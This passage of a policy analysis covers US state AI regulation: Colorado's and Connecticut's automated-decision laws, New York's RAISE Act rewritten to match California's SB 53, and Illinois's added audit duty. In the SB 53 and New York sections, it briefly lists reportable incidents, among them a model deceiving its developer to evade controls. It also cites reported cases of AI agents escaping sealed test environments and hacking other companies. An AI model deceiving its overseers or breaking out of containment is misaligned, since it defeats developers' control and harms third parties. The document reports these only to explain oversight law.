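Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but complained of its "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a group to propose changes. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), attempts to amend the law failed in 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the legislature postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, with a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI pending, the legislature passed SB 26-189 to replace the law before it took effect. Rodriguez was also a sponsor of the replacement,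 according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), links Colorado's retreat to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's delay of its own AI Act.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law, which covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. Developers still have to give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and known limits. Deployers have to announce that they use such a system, which they can do with a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer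 has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it.

That person can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not simply defer to the software. This does more to prevent reviewers from automatically approving the software's decisions than the bills that exempted any decision with a human in it. But people now have to challenge decisions one at a time, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored everyone else. Impact assessments were supposed to find discrimination across a whole system.

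Colorado's duties start on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks them, and businesses and consumer groups still disagree about the implementing rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules. He objected that the state had not estimated the cost to businesses and had promised them only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." At the same hearing in October, EPIC argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

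Connecticut took longer to pass anything. The state Senate approved a revised SB 2 in 2025, but the House never voted on it. In 2026 Maroney wrote a new bill with Lamont and Attorney General William Tong, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). It passed as SB 5, a package that also covers social media and workforce training.

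Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, consider SB 5's rules on AI in employment decisions the part most likely to affect businesses. Employers have to disclose their use of AI but don't have to assess risks or set up internal controls, and the law does not mention algorithmic discrimination. Parts of the law took effect on October 1, 2026, but the employment rules apply only to systems deployed from October 2027.

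Virginia nearly enacted a version of the template in 2025. HB 2094, sponsored by Michelle Maldonado of the steering committee, would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of their systems and try to prevent discrimination. Deployers would have needed to have a risk-management plan or follow an industry-supported framework, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*.

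Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24. He argued in *Governor's Veto* (2025) that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy, and that the bill would be especially hard on startups without large legal departments. Maldonado had already made concessions, and the law firm Davis Polk noted in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025) that observers had considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's.

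The Consumer Federation of America disagreed with Youngkin's reasons for the veto but saw some benefit in it. The group called the bill "extremely weak" and feared that other states would have copied it.

The laws that survived in Colorado and Connecticut are close to the principles in the 2024 open letter. Both require that people be told when AI is involved in certain decisions, and Colorado's also provides for human review. Legislators in many states could agree on that much. The template also included assessments and a duty to prevent discrimination, but neither state kept them.

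### Attacks from both sides

Free-market groups treated the similar bills as a coordinated campaign for heavy regulation. The R Street Institute, a think tank, was among the most vocal critics. In January 2025, its analyst Adam Thierer challenged Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, on social media over the forum's role in promoting the bills. *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, an article on the dispute published by the R Street Institute, also reports that consumer groups objected to an exemption in the bills. Companies could avoid the requirements through "sufficient human review", and the groups expected some companies to have one person approve everything.

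The two camps disagreed about what the law should do, but both had reason to object to its uncertain threshold. A small company might have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the law covered its software, and if the lawyer concluded that it didn't, applicants would gain nothing from the expense.

On February 25, 2025, Polonetsky announced that the Future of Privacy Forum would stop supporting the group. In the organization's statement, he denied importing European-style regulation and described its role as a neutral facilitator. Lawmakers had set the agenda, he wrote, and their cooperation could reduce the risk of a confusing patchwork. He said the organization had played no part in the Texas AI bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee, who had worked on it with a conservative think tank. The organization was withdrawing, he explained, because misperceptions about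 the group could damage its nonpartisan reputation.

The withdrawal didn't end the attacks. On April 7, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Polonetsky a letter demanding records of the group's meetings and the names of everyone who had worked with it. In it, he accused the Future of Privacy Forum of hiding its support for President Biden's AI policy (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). The forum had received federal grants in 2024, and after Trump took office it retitled the press release about them, removing a reference to Biden's executive order. Cruz wondered whether the grants had influenced its work with the states.

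Cruz had a point about the press release, but he offered little evidence that federal money paid for state bills. Polonetsky had already written that the grants supported work on privacy-enhancing technology and did not fund the working group. Cruz's office called the organization "a key player" in creating the Texas bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Neither that release nor the letter identifies anything the organization wrote for the bill.

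The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The group's existence was public, since reporters wrote about it from 2023 and 62 legislators signed a public letter. But the full membership list was not public, and outsiders could not trace who had proposed which clause because the sessions were closed. Consumer advocates had as much reason to care about that as Cruz did, because Workday had sent Maroney a confidential draft.

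The group was still active in May 2025. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reports that members were preparing a letter opposing a proposal in Congress to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy then gave legislators a new place to meet, the State AI Policy Forum, which was first held on September 25, 2025, according to AI CERTs' *Interstate coordination accelerates AI policy harmonization*. That article presents Princeton as taking over the old group's meetings, while Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* describes a new group, with Princeton offering a neutral venue and a fresh start. A university is less likely than a think tank to be accused of promoting its funders' bills, but neither can make a state pass a bill.

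### Other routes to common text

The Uniform Law Commission, an official body of lawyers whom the states appoint, has written matching state laws since 1892. Its committees usually meet three times a year. The commission's *Drafting Committees* explains that the public can attend and take part, and that every draft goes on the commission's website. The working group was not open in this way, and it had no equivalent of the finished act that the commission sends to the states.

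The commission's great success is the Uniform Commercial Code, written with the American Law Institute, which covers sales, bank payments and loans secured by property. Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953, and by the late 1960s every other state had followed except Louisiana, which later adopted most of it. Scott Meyer, a Wyoming commissioner, attributed its spread to commercial certainty, according to Citizen Portal. A bank that lends against goods in another state needs to know that the courts there will recognize its claim. The borrower benefits too, because a confident bank lends more cheaply. Both sides of a transaction therefore had reasons to want the same law, even if they preferred different details.

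The commission's model failed on privacy, where there was no such common interest. The commission approved the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021, a few months after Virginia had passed the law that many other states would copy. The act gave consumers no right to delete their data. All 21 broad state privacy laws include that right, so none of those states used the commission's text. The act was carefully drafted, but it came too late and had no strong constituency.

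The commission has been cautious on AI. In 2023 it set up a committee to study whether states need an act on their own use of AI, including procurement, audits and appeals, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association. Such an act would not cover private employers or lenders, the main subjects of the automated-decision bills.

Even a uniform act can end up differing between states if legislatures amend it before passing it. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* gives the example of an act on consumer debt judgments, which the law firm expected to pass in Pennsylvania only with changes that would satisfy a local legal aid organization.

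At the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), conservative legislators and private-sector members write model bills together, which the legislators take back to their states. Its advocacy arm, ALEC Action (2025), opposed Virginia's HB 2094, arguing that the bill's definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning or algorithms. It also argued that such rules protect large companies from smaller competitors.

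ALEC has its own model bills on AI. One proposes a state AI office that can relax rules for companies testing new products, an approach Utah pioneered. Another, the Right to Compute Act, would let government restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where it has a compelling reason and keeps the restriction narrow. Montana passed a similar law, SB 212, in 2025, which also contains the state's rule on AI-controlled infrastructure.

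Senator Daniel Zolnikov, the Montana sponsor, had signed the working group's open letter a few months earlier. He could agree with Maroney about transparency and human oversight and still pass a law based on a very different view of regulation.

If many states adopted the right-to-compute model, their laws would become more alike, and companies would face fewer new restrictions from agencies and cities. The model would lower compliance costs mainly by discouraging requirements. A later legislature could still pass a stricter law, although opponents could cite the statute against it.

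| Model | What states did with it |
|---|---|
| Connecticut's 2024 automated-decision bill | Colorado enacted a version and replaced it before it took effect; Virginia's governor vetoed another; Connecticut passed a much narrower law |
| Workday's draft | Six states considered bills with similar text; none enacted them |
| Uniform Commercial Code | Every state adopted all or most of it |
| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act | No state enacted it |
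| Right to Compute Act | Montana enacted the first law of this kind |

Governors have now begun a separate effort. On October 1, 2026, Sloan (2026) reported in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* that Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, would develop an AI framework with Mike Braun, Indiana's Republican governor, and others from both parties. They haven't yet produced a common text, but their support matters because governors can veto bills, and the legislators' working group had no way to secure it.

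### Why the common draft didn't become common law

Governors influenced the outcome in all three states that followed the template most closely. Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, Polis pressed for changes from the day he signed Colorado's, and Connecticut passed a law only after Lamont had helped write it. Legislators who agreed with colleagues in other states still had to win over their own governor, and each concession made their bill less like the others.

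Capriglione's bill in Texas changed in a similar way. It began with broad duties to prevent discrimination, but in March 2025 he introduced a much reduced version. The law Texas enacted that June mainly prohibits certain harmful uses of AI and covers only intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* reports that California legislators let a comprehensive proposal like Colorado's die in 2025.

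States also add AI rules to laws they already have. California regulates automated decisions through its privacy agency, whose rules begin on the same day as Colorado's new law. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two. California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy act, such as those with revenue above roughly $28 million, while Colorado's law has no size limit and includes nonprofits. Both cover jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, and Colorado adds insurance and government benefits.

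Colorado and California also give different answers to the old question of how much a tool must contribute to a decision before the rules apply. If a recruiter considers both a score and the application, Colorado's law probably applies, because the score affects the outcome. California's rules don't apply if the recruiter understands the score, analyzes it together with the other information and has the authority to decide. California has in effect accepted the distinction Workday wanted, with a test for whether the human is really involved.

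A national employer can still obey both states' rules because their duties don't contradict each other. It can treat every scoring tool as covered, give the more detailed California notice before using a tool, and send Colorado's explanation after a rejection, though this costs more than following one rule. Some of the overlap that companies complain about comes from within a single state. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Colorado's new law leaves unclear how its requirements fit with the state's existing privacy rules on automated profiling.

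The privacy laws show that legislators working together can do better than this. In a letter published by the California Attorney General's office about the proposed federal moratorium, state privacy enforcers called their laws "remarkably consistent" and credited deliberate collaboration. Maroney used much the same method for AI. But large technology companies had promoted the common privacy text, and the AI template would have required more of them. Few businesses supported it other than firms like Workday, whose support depended on the wording.

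The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094, arguing that states should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly studied the effect on small businesses. The R Street Institute called the bill "burdensome and unnecessary." The bill's similarity to Colorado's law would have kept the added cost down, but that didn't satisfy opponents who didn't want either state to impose the duties. They objected mainly to the cost of regulation, which states can't remove by copying one another's text.

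## New York's RAISE Act rewritten to match California's SB 53

States have copied one another most closely on frontier AI. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed to sign New York's bill only if the legislature replaced most of it with California's wording. The rewrite made it much easier to comply with both laws, and it also removed duties that had little to do with differences between states.

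### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a frontier model and, counting affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

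The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). The company chooses its own danger thresholds, and the act gives no agency the power to reject one as too lax, but the company violates the law if it doesn't follow its framework. It can change the framework if it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days.

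Every frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

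Some risks arise before release, when a company uses a new model for its own work. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Frontier developers of any size have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

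- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way even without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous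 reports.

Only the attorney general can sue over breaches of the publishing and reporting duties, and only large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened California's bill, so the text New York adopted already included concessions to companies.

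### The bill New York passed in June 2025

The bill that passed both houses on June 12, 2025, regulated what companies did with their models as well as what they published. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it.

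The company also had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. The attorney general could obtain a copy on request, redacted only where federal law required. The company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Accounts of this bill often include provisions it didn't contain. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* (2025) records that an earlier version required them, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before the final vote. The text that passed has no whistleblower section either. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly traces both provisions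 to earlier drafts, so Hochul's amendments removed neither.

The spending test has caused similar confusion. BillTrack50 (2025) describes a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million to train, but the bill required both. The cost was the price of the final training run at average published cloud rates, whatever the company paid. A distilled model, which a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one, counted if its own training cost more than $5 million.

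The distillation rule would have covered fewer companies than it seems to, because the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have been exempt.

### How Hochul got California's text

Hochul had most of the bargaining power. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* explains that New York lawmakers traditionally wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her, and that she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. She can also offer to sign a bill in exchange for chapter amendments, which are changes that the legislature enacts afterwards as a separate law.

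Hochul opened with a draft almost identical to SB 53 and treated it as her best offer, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, accepted California's text but won back several provisions. The most important was the 72-hour deadline, which replaced the 15 days in Hochul's draft. They also changed some of the wording, so that New York's frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" its risks, while California's describe how it "approaches" them.

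Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as now setting the de facto national rules for frontier companies. The amendments, S8828, passed the Senate on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). They repeal the original article and replace it with a new one, effective January 1, 2027. The original was to take effect 90 days after signing, so the stricter version appears to have been in effect for only about a week in March.

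Hochul gave different reasons in her approval memo and her public statement. In the memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." This objection to vagueness would apply even if no other state had a frontier law. In the public statement, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she praised "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" and said the federal government was failing to protect the public. She was arguing both for harmonization and for state laws as a hedge against federal inaction.

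Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" that would give companies clearer expectations while there was no federal action. Matching laws also suited OpenAI, whose strategy of "reverse federalism" relies on large states passing similar rules. But companies also wanted a lighter law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to industry pressure, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying.

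The sponsors claimed victory in their joint press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), and said opponents had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety," and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Two New York lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), disagreed in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, where they wrote that the law went no further in substance than California's. Gounardes's claim is defensible when the law is compared with SB 53, which is weaker on several points, but the law was a large retreat from the bill he had passed in June.

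### The three texts compared

| | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; distilled models over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations | Same as amended RAISE |
| Covered firms | Over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Main duties above $500 million in revenue; lighter duties for other frontier developers | Same as amended RAISE |
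| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as amended RAISE |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Audit | None | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | No section | No section | Protects staff who handle these risks |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
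| Ownership disclosure | None | Large developers, at least every two years | None |
| Regulator and rulemaking | Attorney general and emergency services division; no rulemaking power | New office in the Department of Financial Services with rulemaking power; attorney general sues | Office of Emergency Services, with rulemaking only on federal equivalents; attorney general sues |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure | Up to $1 million per violation |

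### Who the revenue threshold leaves out

Suppose a startup spends $150 million on computing to train one frontier model and earns $200 million a year. The bill as passed would have made it a large developer, subject to every duty in the act. Under the amended act, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is below $500 million.

The startup still has to publish the short version of the transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what its risk assessments found. The amended text published by the New York State Senate lets the attorney general seek fines only from large frontier developers, so the startup would break the law if it hid an incident but couldn't be fined under the act. If it had a parent company with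 $400 million in revenue, the two firms together would exceed the revenue threshold, and the startup would take on the extra duties and could be fined.

Route Fifty points out that many AI developers attract enormous investment while earning little, and that the old spending test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues tend to be lower. Low revenue doesn't make a developer's models safer. But revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford a compliance department, and SB 53's findings include the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

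The old test also had a gap, because computing gets cheaper and a company could eventually pass 10^26 operations for $80 million. If one of the world's richest companies trained such a model, the amended act would cover it, but the June bill would not have.

New York could have kept both tests and applied the main duties to any developer that met either one. Its law would then have covered more developers than California's, including the startup in the example, which would have needed a framework. The largest developers, already subject to both laws, would have had no extra compliance work.

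### What New York gave up

The biggest loss was the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the bill passed in June, a court could have found that a company broke this ban even if its paperwork was good. Under the amended act, as under SB 53, the court asks whether the company published the required documents, told the truth in them and followed its own framework, so a company that promises little in its framework is less likely to violate it. The June bill also let the attorney general ask for an injunction, which might have stopped a release, while the amended act provides only for civil penalties.

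A fair argument against the ban is that there is no agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk is reasonable, so a developer might have learned the answer only after being sued. Hochul's complaint about specificity is strongest here. Courts apply reasonableness standards to new technologies, but they usually have past accidents to learn from, and this law is meant to prevent the first one.

The patchwork objection is a much weaker reason for dropping New York's ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to release a dangerous model, so a company could have obeyed both laws by holding it back. The ban would have added legal risk and some legal fees, but most of that burden would have come from regulation itself rather than from differences between the two laws.

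Higher fines also cost nothing to a company that complies, and they don't require a second compliance program. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million, or 6 percent of revenue, to $3 million, or 0.6 percent. The percentage is even smaller for the leading companies, which have revenue in the billions. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which may worry them more than the fine.

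New York also narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report. The June bill covered the theft of a model's weights, the critical failure of a safety control, or a model acting on its own, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's list, under which the theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the industry had succeeded in making only more egregious acts reportable.

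Events in 2026 suggest that near misses are worth knowing about. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases where AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under the June bill, a developer would have struggled to argue that such a breakout was not a safety incident. Under the amended act, it could point out that nobody was injured and that the damage was far below $1 billion. It would then have to report the breakout only if the model had used deception to get around its controls and the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room for argument. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events.

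The amendments also removed the test-record requirement and the attorney general's access to the protocol. These were the closest the passed bill came to an outside check, since a state expert could have read the nearly complete protocol and repeated a company's tests. The amended act requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but doesn't require the company to let them evaluate a model. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that outside involvement remains almost entirely up to developers. Illinois later added an audit requirement to the text New York and California share.

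Whistleblower protection is the oddest omission, since Hochul wanted California's law, which includes it. New York's general labor law does protect employees who report dangers to the public, and Spangler reports that Attorney General Letitia James publicized a portal for technology workers with information about dangerous AI development. But neither the portal nor the amended act gives safety researchers the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. Adding California's whistleblower chapter would have made the two laws more alike and New York's stronger.

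### What New York gained

California's text added some duties that the June bill lacked. Developers have to publish a transparency report for every new frontier model, while the June bill required only a general protocol. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. In New York they need the regulator's agreement to follow a different schedule, while in California they choose the schedule themselves.

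The harm threshold also became stricter, dropping from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries in the June bill to more than 50. The new definition also covers a model that evades human control, even if no crime is involved. Companies had already been publishing frameworks and model cards voluntarily, so the change is modest for the most careful developers, though they can no longer quietly stop publishing them.

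The new regulator may prove to be the most valuable gain. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, sits in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it. It can make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their safety frameworks. It could therefore restore some of the lost disclosure without another legislative vote. The deployment ban would be much harder to restore by rule, because the amended act doesn't contain one.

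From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act. It can also share incident reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states. If that worked, a small state without AI staff could benefit from New York's information without passing its own frontier AI law.

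So far, the office is small. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10 and that James announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, with hiring still under way. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit as part of a wider crackdown by the states. The office needs people who understand the models to make good use of its rulemaking power, and it's too early to tell whether New York will find enough of them.

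New York dropped the deployment ban but added a registration requirement that California doesn't have. Before operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the developer or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50 percent or more. Knowing who controls a developer is useful if something goes wrong, but the filing does little to make a model safer.

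### The federal-equivalence clause

Under both laws, a developer can use the federal-equivalence clause only for the duty to report critical safety incidents, not for the safety framework, the transparency report or the summaries of internal-use risks.

If a federal agency began to require developers to report serious AI incidents within 48 hours, nothing would change automatically in New York. DIGIT would have to decide whether the federal requirement is substantially equivalent to New York's reporting duty or stricter, and whether the federal government intends it to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If the requirement meets both conditions, DIGIT may designate it by regulation but doesn't have to. The requirement doesn't need to mention New York to qualify.

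A developer that wants to use the federal route then declares this to DIGIT. After that, it satisfies New York's reporting duty as long as it follows the federal rule, and it sends New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. Breaking the federal rule also violates the New York act. The developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to reporting under state law.

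If the federal government later weakens the rule to a 30-day deadline, the rule no longer meets the conditions and DIGIT must revoke its designation. The 72-hour duty then applies again. The act sets no deadline for revocation, so a reluctant office could let a weak federal rule replace the state's for some time.

SB 53's clause works almost the same way, except that California's Office of Emergency Services makes the decision and the act doesn't require copies of the federal reports. In both states, a state agency decides whether a federal standard is good enough, but Congress could preempt either state's rule without meeting that state's standard.

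The clause preserves the state's protection against weak federal rules better than a simple promise to defer to federal law would, because the state duty returns when the federal one is weakened. It can also give federal guidance legal force. A guidance document, which is normally not binding, can qualify as a federal standard, and a developer that chooses to follow it and then ignores it breaks state law.

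The savings for companies are small, and they depend on the strictest state. A ten-day federal reporting deadline would be tighter than California's 15 days, so California could accept it. To accept it, New York would have to call ten days substantially equivalent to its own 72 hours, which would be hard to defend. A developer could then use the federal route in California but would still have to report separately to New York.

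### A template that may change

New York copied SB 53 as it stood in 2025, but California may change it. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), Newsom has not yet required a kill switch but has asked experts to consider one, along with independent audits.

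LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom released a broad set of recommendations on November 18. His office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them as next steps toward mandatory safety standards. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

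None of these changes would apply in New York automatically. DIGIT could match a new reporting duty by rule, but a new definition of a frontier model or a mandatory audit would probably require new legislation. Until New York acted, the laws would differ again, and companies could object to the difference even if California had only made its law more protective. Hochul has said that New York could look into a kill switch too, so the two states may keep moving together, this time toward stricter rules.

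Matching California's text hasn't satisfied the White House. When Spangler reported on DIGIT's first hire, a White House official replied that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. The New York and California frontier laws don't conflict, since a developer that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The objection to restrictive states dictating national policy would remain even if the two laws were identical.

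## Illinois adds an audit to the shared text

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker made Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law when he signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of the act repeats what California and New York had already enacted. The main addition is an annual third-party audit of whether large frontier developers follow their own published safety frameworks. New York's legislators had dropped an audit requirement before passing the RAISE Act.

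### What Illinois copied

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines its main terms in almost the same words as the California and New York laws. Where those two differ, Illinois usually took the stricter version.

| Part of SB 315 | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | California and New York |
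| Safety framework on ten subjects, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks | California and New York |
| 72 hours to report an incident; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Ownership statement and fees | New York, but with renewal every year instead of every two |
| Whistleblower protection and an anonymous internal channel | California |
| Ban on local rules for frontier models | California |
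| Risk summaries in machine-readable form | New |
| Annual third-party audit | New |
| Audit condition for accepting a federal standard | New |

However, an Illinois framework has to describe only how a company "approaches" its risks, without the extra detail that New York requires. Illinois also kept the same narrow list of reportable incidents as the other two states. New York's AI office has explicit power to consider new reporting duties, but the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Illinois act, does not.

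Illinois requires an internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised one. The updates are new compared with New York's law, but California's SB 53 already requires them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless counts the channel, including the updates, as an improvement on California's law. The act's ban on local rules covers only frontier models, not AI in general as the law firm describes it, so it doesn't stop Chicago from regulating hiring software, for example.

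The copying and rearranging left at least one mistake. The act exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Until the legislature corrects the number, a safety researcher who reports to the state can't be sure the exemption applies.

### How the audit works

Developers must report incidents and file ownership statements starting January 1, 2027. The framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

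The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The act doesn't create a license for auditors or name a body to approve them.

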